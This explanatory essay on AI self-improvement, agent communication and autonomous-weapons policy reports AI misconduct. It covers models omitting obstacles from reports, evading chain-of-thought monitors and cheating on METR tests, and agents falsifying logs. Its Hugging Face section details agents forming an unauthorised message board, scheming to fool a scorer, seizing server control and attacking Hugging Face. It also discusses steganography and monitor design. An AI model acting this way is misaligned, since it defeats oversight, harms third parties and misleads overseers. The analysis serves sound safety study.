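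OpenAI reports two other changes that would make self-improvement harder to follow. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work, and Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. A research manager who relies on the model's own account of an experiment would get an overly optimistic picture, even though neither change is evidence of deliberate scheming.

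OpenAI considers a worse case in its account of how self-improvement could go wrong. A model doing research could alter evaluation code or results, produce unsuitable training data, or mislead researchers about experiments. The changes might look like ordinary work and do no harm at the time, but later compromise the safety measures for future models. The company would then be checking for loss of control using records the model had falsified.

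### Why the share of work is not the speed

Anthropic has tried to measure AI's contribution directly. According to the R&D Automation Index it published in September 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Even an increase from under 1% to 26% in six months may speed up the work only modestly, rather than set off a runaway process. Suppose that Claude does its 26% ten times faster than people would, and that the rest of the work goes on as before. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 76.6 days, with 74 for the people's part and 2.6 for Claude's, so it would go about 1.3 times as fast. If Claude did its part instantly, the project would still take 74 days, which is about 1.35 times as fast.

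Engineers call this calculation Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Total speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Total speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

If AI is ten times faster, a company would have to hand over about 56% of the work to double its speed, and about 89% to reach OpenAI's fivefold figure. The table also shows that an index like Anthropic's would be least useful when the change in the share of work handed over is a poor guide to the change in speed. A large rise, from 1% to 26%, changes the speed very little, while a small one, from 90% to 99%, can multiply it by ten if the AI is fast enough.

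These figures assume that the work Claude leads would have taken 26% of everybody's time, but "led" doesn't mean that. If the tasks it leads are mostly quick ones that used to take a tenth of everybody's time, the speed-up is only about 1.1. If they used to take half, it is 1.8. Some may also be experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before, and on those Claude adds work without saving time.

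The assumption that people's work doesn't get faster is even more doubtful, since they use Claude for that too. If Claude makes them 1.5 times as fast at everything they still lead, their part of the project falls from 74 days to about 49, and the total speed-up rises to 1.9 times. Most of the gain then comes from work that people lead, which the 26% figure leaves out.

So Anthropic's high index is compatible with its finding that it had not seen a sustained twofold acceleration. METR's November estimate of roughly doubled progress on well-specified tasks is closer to that threshold. Whether it meets the threshold depends on whether Anthropic counts progress on those tasks as progress in general.

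### Does the loop feed itself?

People worry about recursive self-improvement because each gain might make the next one come sooner. A company that doubles its research speed once and stays there has become faster without starting that cycle.

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on two opposing effects. Better AI speeds up research, but the easiest improvements usually come first, so later ones take more work. Suppose a company takes twelve months to double its AI's ability, AI does all the research, and each doubling of ability doubles the speed of the work. If each new doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the next one takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months, and the following two take just under 7 and about 5. Progress keeps accelerating, and under these assumptions the company would get through an unlimited number of doublings within four years. Something, such as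 a shortage of chips, would have to slow progress before then.

If each doubling takes two and a half times as much work as the last, the same company slows down. The doublings take 12 months, then 15, then nearly 19. Its AI is still building better AI with nobody else involved, so the process would meet the ordinary definition of recursive self-improvement, but it would not cause an intelligence explosion.

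The result changes a great deal if people stay involved. In the favourable case, each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last. If AI does only 26% of the research, doubling its ability speeds up the whole by about 1.15 times, so the next doubling takes nearly 16 months and progress slows. With these numbers, AI would have to do more than two-thirds of the work for even the first gain to speed up the next. After that, the people's share would take up more and more of the time, and progress would slow again unless the company handed more of the work to AI. Narayanan welcomes this human bottleneck, but it also means that a company in a hurry gains most by removing the people.

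Waiting for computers could slow the loop in the same way. An AI that thinks of experiments a hundred times faster still has to wait for chips to run them, and better AI doesn't immediately produce more chips.

The numbers in these examples are invented. Finding the real ones would require knowing how much work and computing went into each improvement at a company, how much of the work AI did, and how much harder the later improvements were to find. The developers hold those records. To outsiders, fast progress also has other possible explanations. Kavukcuoglu credits self-improvement for Gemini's recent leap, but Mathur notes that Google's parent company, Alphabet, expects to spend around $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related work. Some of the leap presumably came from that spending. Mowshowitz similarly suggests that Anthropic's faster progress on the Epoch index may partly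 reflect the company catching up with OpenAI in ability and resources.

### What outsiders could measure

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for self-improvement before its launch in June 2026, with access to the model's raw chain of thought. It concluded that Sol didn't enable fully automated AI research or reach OpenAI's Critical level, but it couldn't reliably measure the model's ability. METR usually measures ability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Sol cheated in these tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated, and the result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

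| How METR treats cheating | Sol's time horizon |
|---|---|
| as failure, its standard rule | about 11.3 hours |
| as success | more than 270 hours |
| leaves those attempts out | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 |

That is awkward for the LessWrong contributor's own proposal, which is to halt development when an independent body finds that the time horizon has passed two months. The contributor chose two months, or about 350 working hours, because a good researcher needs roughly that long to write a paper without AI that a leading AI conference would accept. The contributor also estimates that the horizon doubles about every three and a half months. If METR counts cheating as failure, a model improving at that rate from Sol's level would pass two months in late 2027. If it counts cheating as success, the model would have done so by August 2026. METR considers none of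 its figures for Sol robust, so neither date is reliable. The proposal is still better than "superhuman research scientist", because two people could at least agree on what they were trying to measure.

OpenAI has suggested a different metric, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text. It would combine this with other evaluations to set shared limits on capability. If every laboratory published its scores on the same texts, outsiders could see whether progress was speeding up. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI produced its published scores with internal code, so nobody else can verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's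 coverage.

Outside evaluators could learn more by measuring the company along with the model. They could choose a random sample of research projects, give half the teams the newest model and the other half last year's, and compare how long the teams take to reach the same result. That would measure speed directly, without anyone deciding which tasks AI "led". The test would slow the company's research during a race, because half the teams would have worse tools. But a few tests a year would be enough, and a twofold difference would show up in a reasonably large sample. Evaluators would also need to test the models that staff use internally, since those are the ones used for research.

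Control is harder to measure because a company's speed doesn't show whether it has kept control. OpenAI has proposed that the safety criteria for passing the first capability limit should focus on whether people can monitor what models are doing, which it finds harder as models become more capable. Schmidt made a similar point at TED about not knowing what a computer is learning. Astra's greater skill at evading chain-of-thought monitors suggests that models are becoming harder to monitor, but no laboratory has agreed on a value of this measure at which it would stop.

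Evaluators could also test the staff. They could pick changes that AI made to the training process in the past month and ask the responsible engineers to explain what each change does and why they approved it. They could also plant harmful changes among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch before the next training run begins. If reviewers caught 95% in January and 60% in June, the company would be losing control of its research, even if its models behaved well in tests. Governments and companies would still have to agree on how low the figure could fall before somebody had to act, which would be easier while every company was still scoring well.

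## Can anyone tell when AI systems communicate in ways humans cannot follow?

The invented language Schmidt described at TED is one way people can lose track of what agents are telling each other. Agents can also write plain English where nobody checks, hide messages in innocent-looking text, or exchange the numbers they compute with instead of words.

| What the agents do | How it comes about | What an observer sees | Can people recover the meaning? |
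|---|---|---|---|
| write ordinary language where nobody is looking | agents find a shared place to leave text, or a developer stores messages and never reads them | nothing, until somebody looks | yes |
| use a compressed or invented code | training rewards results and not good English, or engineers supply a faster format | fragments, symbols or noise | often, with a decoder or enough context |
| hide a meaning in ordinary text | the agents share an association or a key that readers lack | an innocent message | rarely, since nothing prompts anyone to look |
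| exchange internal numerical states | engineers connect the models directly | long lists of numbers | only partly, with research tools |

### Facebook's bots and GibberLink

The best-known "invented language" comes from a Facebook experiment. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained bots to bargain over books, hats and balls. Each bot had private values for the items and scored points for the items it got. The bots first learned from negotiations between people, then practised against each other. When the researchers let both bots keep learning during this practice, their language drifted from English. One wrote "balls have zero to me to me to me". The score depended only on the deal, so nothing rewarded the bots for staying comprehensible.

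The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they kept one bot in each pair fixed, which kept the other's language recognisable as English. Some news outlets reported this as Facebook shutting down an AI that had invented a secret language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected that changing the settings of an experiment isn't the same as unplugging an AI.

The experiment partly supports Schmidt's worry, because agents rewarded only for results have no reason to stick to human language. But the researchers fixed the problem by changing the training, which is a much milder response than switching the agents off.

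Two software engineers, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko, built the GibberLink demonstration of February 2025 at a hackathon in London. In it, an AI assistant telephones a hotel about a wedding, another AI answers, and once each has established that the other is a machine, they switch from speech to beeps. The agents didn't invent anything, although the exchange sounds like exactly what Schmidt described. The engineers had told them to make the switch, and the beeps came from ggwave, a free program for sending data by sound. Anyone with a copy could turn the beeps back into text, and the video showed the text on screen.

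Whether people "can't understand" a message depends on who they are and what software they have. An engineer with a laptop could have read every word of that call, even though a receptionist listening to it couldn't have followed it.

### Meanings hidden in ordinary text

A message can also look readable and still carry information that its readers miss. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers that never mentioned animals. They then trained another copy of the same original model on those lists. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before the training. The effect disappeared when the two models did not come from the same original.

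The second model picked up the preference for owls only through training, and the first wasn't trying to communicate it. But no human reader could have detected that preference in the numbers, and related models may share other associations that people don't.

Deliberate concealment seems to be harder. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al., 2025) found that the models of the time generally couldn't hide even short messages from a monitor without extra help from the experimenters. Those models are now old, and chain-of-thought text is becoming a less reliable guide to a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI had seen no evidence of Astra concealing its reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. That finding is about what a model writes while it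 works, so it doesn't establish whether several agents could hide messages to each other.

### Exchanging internal states

A language model computes with long lists of numbers and uses them to choose each word. Choosing a word discards most of the information in those numbers. When one agent writes to another, the sender converts its internal state into words and the receiver builds a new state from them. Engineers have been trying to remove both steps.

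*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a single model that reasoned by feeding its internal state back into itself as the next input, instead of writing out each step. It solved 97% of the problems in a logic test where it helps to keep several routes open at once, compared with about 78% when it reasoned in writing. On school mathematics, it scored 34%, compared with 43% when it reasoned in writing.

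Work in 2025 extended the idea to communication between models. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to convert one model's stored internal state into a form another model could use. The pair were roughly 3 to 5% more accurate than models exchanging text, and about twice as fast. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had teams of agents share internal states. It reported accuracy up to 14.6% higher than the alternatives tested, and answers about four times as fast.

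These experiments used fairly small models on standard tests, so the gains may not carry over to frontier models. They still support Schmidt's guess at TED that agents could work more efficiently without human language. But they also suggest that the change may not happen as he imagined, with an agent deciding to switch languages. In all three experiments, engineers made the change deliberately, and a company could adopt it as a routine upgrade to save time and money.

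That makes the line easier to enforce in one way, because a regulator could ask a developer before deployment whether its agents exchange internal states. But if the fourfold speed-up held for frontier models, a developer that stuck to readable text would have much slower agents than competitors that didn't.

### The Hugging Face message board

The agents in the most serious incident so far used none of these methods. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, supposedly isolated from one another, and told each to attack a particular program using one specified flaw. About 1,200 of them found one another and sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody at OpenAI had approved. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’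 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, prepared it at OpenAI's offices.

Around 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Many agents also had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use couldn't get them what they needed. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

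The agents could all reach an internal server that supplied software packages. On 8 July one of them noticed that it could create folders there and that other agents could see the folders' names. It had concluded that its task was impossible, so it asked for ideas in the name of a new folder. Three hours after that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. When one agent found the board, it wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

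To pass, an agent had to retrieve a secret string from the program it was attacking. Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the string without attacking anything. But they had read a paper describing the test, and they believed that an automated scorer would check their records and reject any string they hadn't obtained in the permitted way. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have submitted the string and passed. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and their search for information about it led to the attack on Hugging Face.

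The agents became fairly organised. One of them, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Others introduced personal mailboxes and words such as HOLD and VETO to stop agents interfering with one another's work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Agents also ran experiments for the group at the risk of failing their own tasks, sometimes under pressure from agents whose job was to recruit them.

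On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents used weaknesses in the site's software to take control of some of its servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for several hours joined in. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) dated the break-in to 9 July, but OpenAI's later, more detailed timeline dates it to 11 July.

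### Could people read the messages?

People could read the messages, with a lot of work. The first message on the main board was `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. The agent was asking for help because nothing in the program used the output of the bug it had to exploit. METR thinks agents put "zz" at the start so that messages would appear first in reverse alphabetical order. The rest is English shorthand mixed with names and task numbers.

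Most of the board looked like gibberish. About 87% of its roughly 1.2 million entries were fragments of files that agents had encoded and split up to fit the space. The investigators identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them. Most of the others were incomplete or corrupted transfers, so the encoding itself wasn't secret.

The shorthand caused more trouble. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and found out only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. They never worked out what one message meant by binding a "forge". The agents often seemed to immediately understand messages that had too little context for a human reader. METR suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, agents can develop something close to a private language using only English words, by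 leaving out what they all already know.

No one person could have kept up with the board by reading it. At 30 seconds each, the roughly 63,000 messages that weren't files would take 525 hours to read, so following the five busiest days would have taken about 13 people reading eight hours a day. The agents' own records were far longer. METR reviewed about 1,300 of them, many running to millions of tokens, the short chunks of text that models process. At one million tokens each, reading them all at normal speed would take one person more than 30 working years.

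METR therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. This is the "AI checking AI" that Schmidt predicted in Noema, and it worked only moderately well. Sol's reports totaled more than a thousand pages, contained errors that the investigators took a while to catch, and often adopted the point of view of the agent under review. In one case Sol failed to say clearly that an agent had submitted malicious code under a dishonest description. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that Sol misled it.

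Agents also experimented with falsifying the logs of their own actions, and at least 96 of the records contain faked results. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to spot.

Still, the agents made little effort to hide from people. They often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but very rarely about avoiding human attention. Many wrote openly that they were breaking the rules. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A person who saw that sentence on 11 July would have understood it immediately. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

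### Who noticed, and what stopped the agents

The July board followed an earlier one. OpenAI's technical report traces the practice of leaving notes to 12 May, when an agent in training left one on the same package server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began writing their own. OpenAI's staff then had several chances to notice what was happening.

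| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| around 26 May | a team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | agents kept using the server to communicate in June |
| 27 June | a security alert, which staff traced to a test whose agents were using a message board | on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | the server had failed under heavy agent activity, and agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July |
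| 19 July | an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the test, shut the board down and connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July |

The most revealing decision came on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff decided that an alert wasn't a reason to stop, although they had traced it to the right test and knew that the company's agents were using a message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted this decision on the day OpenAI published its report. The report adds that when testing resumed in July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents hadn't understood that the board existed or that the communication was important. OpenAI had therefore detected the communication 23 days before it acted on it, and the language the agents were using played no part in the delay.

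OpenAI didn't stop the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, and all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. METR doesn't know why, but thinks some outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The board remained, and a later group of agents rediscovered it and adopted the signing scheme.

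OpenAI is the only source for this account of who knew what and when. The company set the scope of METR's investigation, which excluded the May boards, the quality of OpenAI's response and the effectiveness of its safeguards.

OpenAI has since paused some of its training and extended its monitoring. The monitors on its internal work alert people who can stop that work, and similar monitors now cover customers' use of Astra with tools, according to the Astra system card. The technical report claims that the current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents wrote so openly, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed it. An earlier alert wouldn't have helped if staff had responded to it as they did on 27 June.

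A change to the default response may matter more. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the default was to continue unless somebody found a reason to stop.

### Unintelligible or unobserved?

Schmidt's wording does badly on these cases. The table adds ordinary encrypted web traffic, which people without the key can't read by design.

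| Case | Could people understand it? | Was anyone watching? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's bots | partly | yes | none |
| GibberLink | yes, with free software | yes | none |
| Models exchanging internal states in experiments | no | yes | none |
| Encrypted web traffic | not without the key | usually not | usually none |
| Hugging Face message board | yes, with effort | some staff, who let it continue | a serious break-in |

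Read literally, a rule against unintelligible communication would apply to every phone that connects to a bank, but not to the July case, the only one in the table where agents did serious damage. Schmidt's limit is narrower because it also includes actions. He said in Noema that it comes when agents "communicate and do things" that people don't understand. But the agents' actions in July weren't hard to understand either, once someone examined them.

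"Unobserved" would have been a better word for the July board, though it needs a tighter definition. A log that a company keeps but never opens isn't observed in any useful sense, and no staff could read everything that thousands of agents write. Agents also have good reasons to communicate. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to one another through an official tool, and says that communication between agents is "not inherently problematic". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*, the company identified "unauthorized, persistent message boards" as central to what went wrong.

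A workable version might therefore allow agents to communicate only through channels their developer has set up and monitors, and require staff to stop the run if agents use any other. Two informed people could usually agree on whether agents had crossed that line, since a company knows which channels it has built. The warning would also come early, because the note of 12 May would have crossed the line 60 days before agents took control of a Hugging Face server.

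The red line would also be crossed often. When OpenAI reviewed one training run that had contributed to the research model, it found unauthorised communication throughout. The overall rate stayed roughly flat, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. A company that had to retire a model after every unauthorised note would soon have a strong reason not to look for them. Staff could realistically stop the run and investigate each time, and reserve a full shut-off for agents that keep finding new channels or use them to attack something.

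The rule would be harder to apply once agents belong to different owners. Schmidt told Noema that "your agent, my agent, her agent and his agent" will combine to solve problems. In July every agent on the board belonged to OpenAI, which could eventually collect all the records. If the agents had come from four companies, each company would have had only its own part of the conversation, and the other three might not have known about a channel that one had approved.

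Hidden meanings would also get past the rule, because the agents would be using an approved channel and a monitor would see ordinary English. A developer could have a separate program paraphrase each message before delivering it. That would keep the plain meaning and probably destroy most patterns that depend on exact wording, but it would also slow the agents down and sometimes garble a technical detail.

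Schmidt's original wording works best when agents communicate by exchanging internal states. A developer that connects its agents this way has approved the channel and can record every number that passes through it. It would therefore satisfy a rule against unobserved communication while knowing very little about what its agents were telling each other.

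## What counts as access to weapons

At TED, Schmidt named "direct access to weapons" as a red line but didn't explain the phrase. It could describe several arrangements that differ greatly in how much they leave for people to do.

| What the AI does | What a person still does | Does "direct access" cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| chooses a target and fires | switches the weapon on, and perhaps watches | yes |
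| proposes targets | approves or rejects each one | no, unless the approval is a formality |
| can order a nuclear launch | nothing | yes |
| warns of a nuclear attack or advises on a response | decides whether to launch | no |
| breaks into computers | sets the task | arguably |
| designs a biological weapon | makes and releases it | no |

What counts as access depends mostly on the word "direct", which suggests that no person stands between the system's decision and the weapon's effect. An AI system that tells an artillery officer where to aim has a lot of influence over the gun, but the officer can refuse to fire.

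Schmidt also didn't say how the system would have gained access. In 2023 he worried about a computer reaching weapons systems by itself, without anyone intending it. But a general who installs AI in a missile launcher deliberately gives it direct access. Schmidt can hardly want to unplug every such system, since he told PBS in December 2024 that the right model for war is to have weapons at the front, "networked and controlled by AI", and people well behind. Gizmodo's *Eric Schmidt Says AI Is Becoming Dangerously Powerful*, which quotes the remark, adds that he wanted humans to stay in the loop and keep "meaningful" control.

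So his red line is probably about weapons that an AI system can use outside human control. He said something similar at TED shortly after listing his criteria. When asked about military uses of AI, he cited a US rule called 3000.09, "generally known as 'human in the loop' or 'meaningful human control'", according to Coconote's transcript. If that rule did what he said, it would supply the definition his red line lacks.

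### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing the 2012 version. It contains neither of the phrases Schmidt used. It requires that commanders and operators of a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the department kept this wording from the old version, and it has been central to the US position at the United Nations. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the directive does not define "appropriate levels". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version a missed opportunity to clear up such ambiguities.

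The definitions of the weapons are more precise. An autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, so a missile sent to destroy the four tanks on a certain road is semi-autonomous. A model of tank doesn't count as a specific group, so a missile sent to find and destroy any tank of that model in a valley is autonomous.

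The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Most of them need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before the military puts them into use. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask for more instructions. Before the weapon enters use, they must also verify that operators have clear procedures for switching its functions off.

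The main exemption from this review covers systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire only at equipment and an operator supervises them. The operator can stop such a system but doesn't have to approve each shot. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for any weapon if there is an urgent military need.

| Phrase | What it would require | Is it in the directive? |
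|---|---|---|
| human in the loop | usually, that a person approves each attack | no |
| human on the loop | usually, that a person watches and can stop an attack | not as a general rule, but some supervised weapons skip the senior review |
| meaningful human control | no agreed definition | no |
| appropriate levels of human judgment | no definition | yes |

Schmidt's description at TED made the directive sound stricter than it is. A weapon that selects its own targets and fires without a person approving each shot can comply with it.

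He described the policy more carefully in March 2026, according to the transcript of the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026). He had chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon on technology, when it drew up ethical guidelines for military AI. He said the board had concluded that AI wasn't reliable enough to make lethal decisions and probably wouldn't be for a very long time. The board therefore wanted any automated use of lethal force to have prior testing, limits on time and space, and a human overseer. The directive includes the testing and the limits, but it replaces the overseer with "appropriate levels of human judgment", which may or may not require a person to monitor the system.

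The directive includes the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which are based on the board's work. One principle requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This is the closest US weapons policy comes to Schmidt's unplugging, although it requires only that people be able to switch the weapon off, not that they do so.

The directive also has limits that matter for Schmidt's red line. It excludes cyber capabilities. It binds the Defense Department but not the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, as Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes. The department can also rewrite the directive. In June, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the president wanted the armed forces to adopt AI faster. A presidential memorandum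 that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on weapons autonomy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story. That deadline fell in early September, so a newer version may already be in force or close to it.

Congress could settle some of this by law. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But that same month, Tan argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) that there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

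### When approval becomes a formality

The Pentagon says its AI doesn't "autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. It was responding to a Bloomberg story, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, about an unpublished targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026. The doctrine describes a future shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and that the military needs unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide them.

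Speed can make human approval worthless even if nobody changes the rules. Suppose ten officers each spend eight hours a day reviewing targets that an AI system proposes. If it proposes 100 a day, they have 48 minutes for each one. At 1,000 they have just under five minutes, and at 10,000 they have 29 seconds. If 1% of the 10,000 are mistakes, the officers have to find 100 wrong targets a day.

Schmidt has recognized this problem. According to Jaworek, who works at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, he said at one of its events that "compression of time puts meaningful human control at risk." But his red line doesn't reflect this, because a system still doesn't have "direct" access to weapons if a person hurriedly approves its every proposal. A better test would be based on how long reviewers have and how many bad targets they catch. Commanders could measure both in exercises by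 adding known mistakes to the target list.

### Drones in Ukraine, including Schmidt's

Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. That figure includes drones that a pilot steers all the way to the target, so it is a poor measure of how many casualties autonomous drones cause. But jamming can cut the pilot's radio link, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to add software that flies the last stretch without the pilot. The directive would call such a drone semi-autonomous if the pilot chose the target. The drone is autonomous if the software picks another target after losing the first, and adding that ability may take only a software update.

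The United States wants many more such weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The command is still a concept that the Pentagon plans to put in place by October 2027, and Congress may need to grant some of its powers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026).

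Schmidt's own company White Stork has supplied Ukraine with drones that use AI. Another of his companies, Swift Beat, agreed in July 2025 to supply Ukraine with large numbers of drones, including interceptors that attack other drones. At TED, Schmidt said he had done a lot of military work and was still doing it.

Gizmodo accused Schmidt of warning about dangerous AI while selling the solution, in an article that includes no reply from him. At the museum he made a general case for military AI, saying that all war is terrible, but if a country has to fight, AI may make it more accurate. He said AI is now far better than people at recognising things and at planning, and added, "That's not the same thing as lethality." This explains why he thinks such drones are worth building, but it doesn't address whether someone who sells them should define the red line.

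Schmidt has a financial reason to prefer a narrow reading of "direct access", which is a more specific conflict of interest than the one Gizmodo described. A narrow reading permits a drone that follows a target its pilot has chosen, while a broad reading could ban it. There is no evidence that he chose his words for financial reasons, and the directive makes much the same distinction. But a government that wanted to use his red line would do better to get its definition of "direct" from someone else.

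### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to set its own limits on military use of Claude, and the Pentagon blacklisted it. They were negotiating a $200 million contract, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

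Anthropic argued that AI models aren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, as Schmidt's board had also concluded. The Pentagon answered that private companies shouldn't be able to constrain military action. When the talks failed, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that could expose military systems to sabotage. He did so under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

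| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Hegseth issues the formal designation |
| late March | Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocks the designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules that the Pentagon acted illegally under one of the laws |
| 25 September | a federal appeals court in Washington upholds the designation under the other law, by two votes to one |
| mid-October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
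| 20 October | 17 former national security officials support the request |
| 18 November | the government asks the court to refuse |

The latest step is the government's filing, which Foretek (2026) reported on in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other parts of the government can still use it, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

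The rulings don't quite contradict each other. Lin found the Pentagon's action "illegal and baseless", The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reported. The appeals judges didn't dispute her finding that the law before her required a bad motive and that Anthropic had none, but they held that the law before them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, doesn't require one. They pointed to an agency whose researchers Claude had declined to help, and to a possible military operation that Anthropic had said would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if the model stopped cooperating during an operation.

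That reasoning creates a problem for Schmidt's red line. A developer that can stop its model from operating a weapon has something like the power to unplug it, and two of the three judges accepted that the military may treat this power as a danger. The military's concern is reasonable, because a commander can't depend on equipment that its supplier might disable in the middle of a battle. But the 17 former officials also have a reasonable concern, that companies will hesitate to build in safeguards if a safeguard can get them blacklisted.

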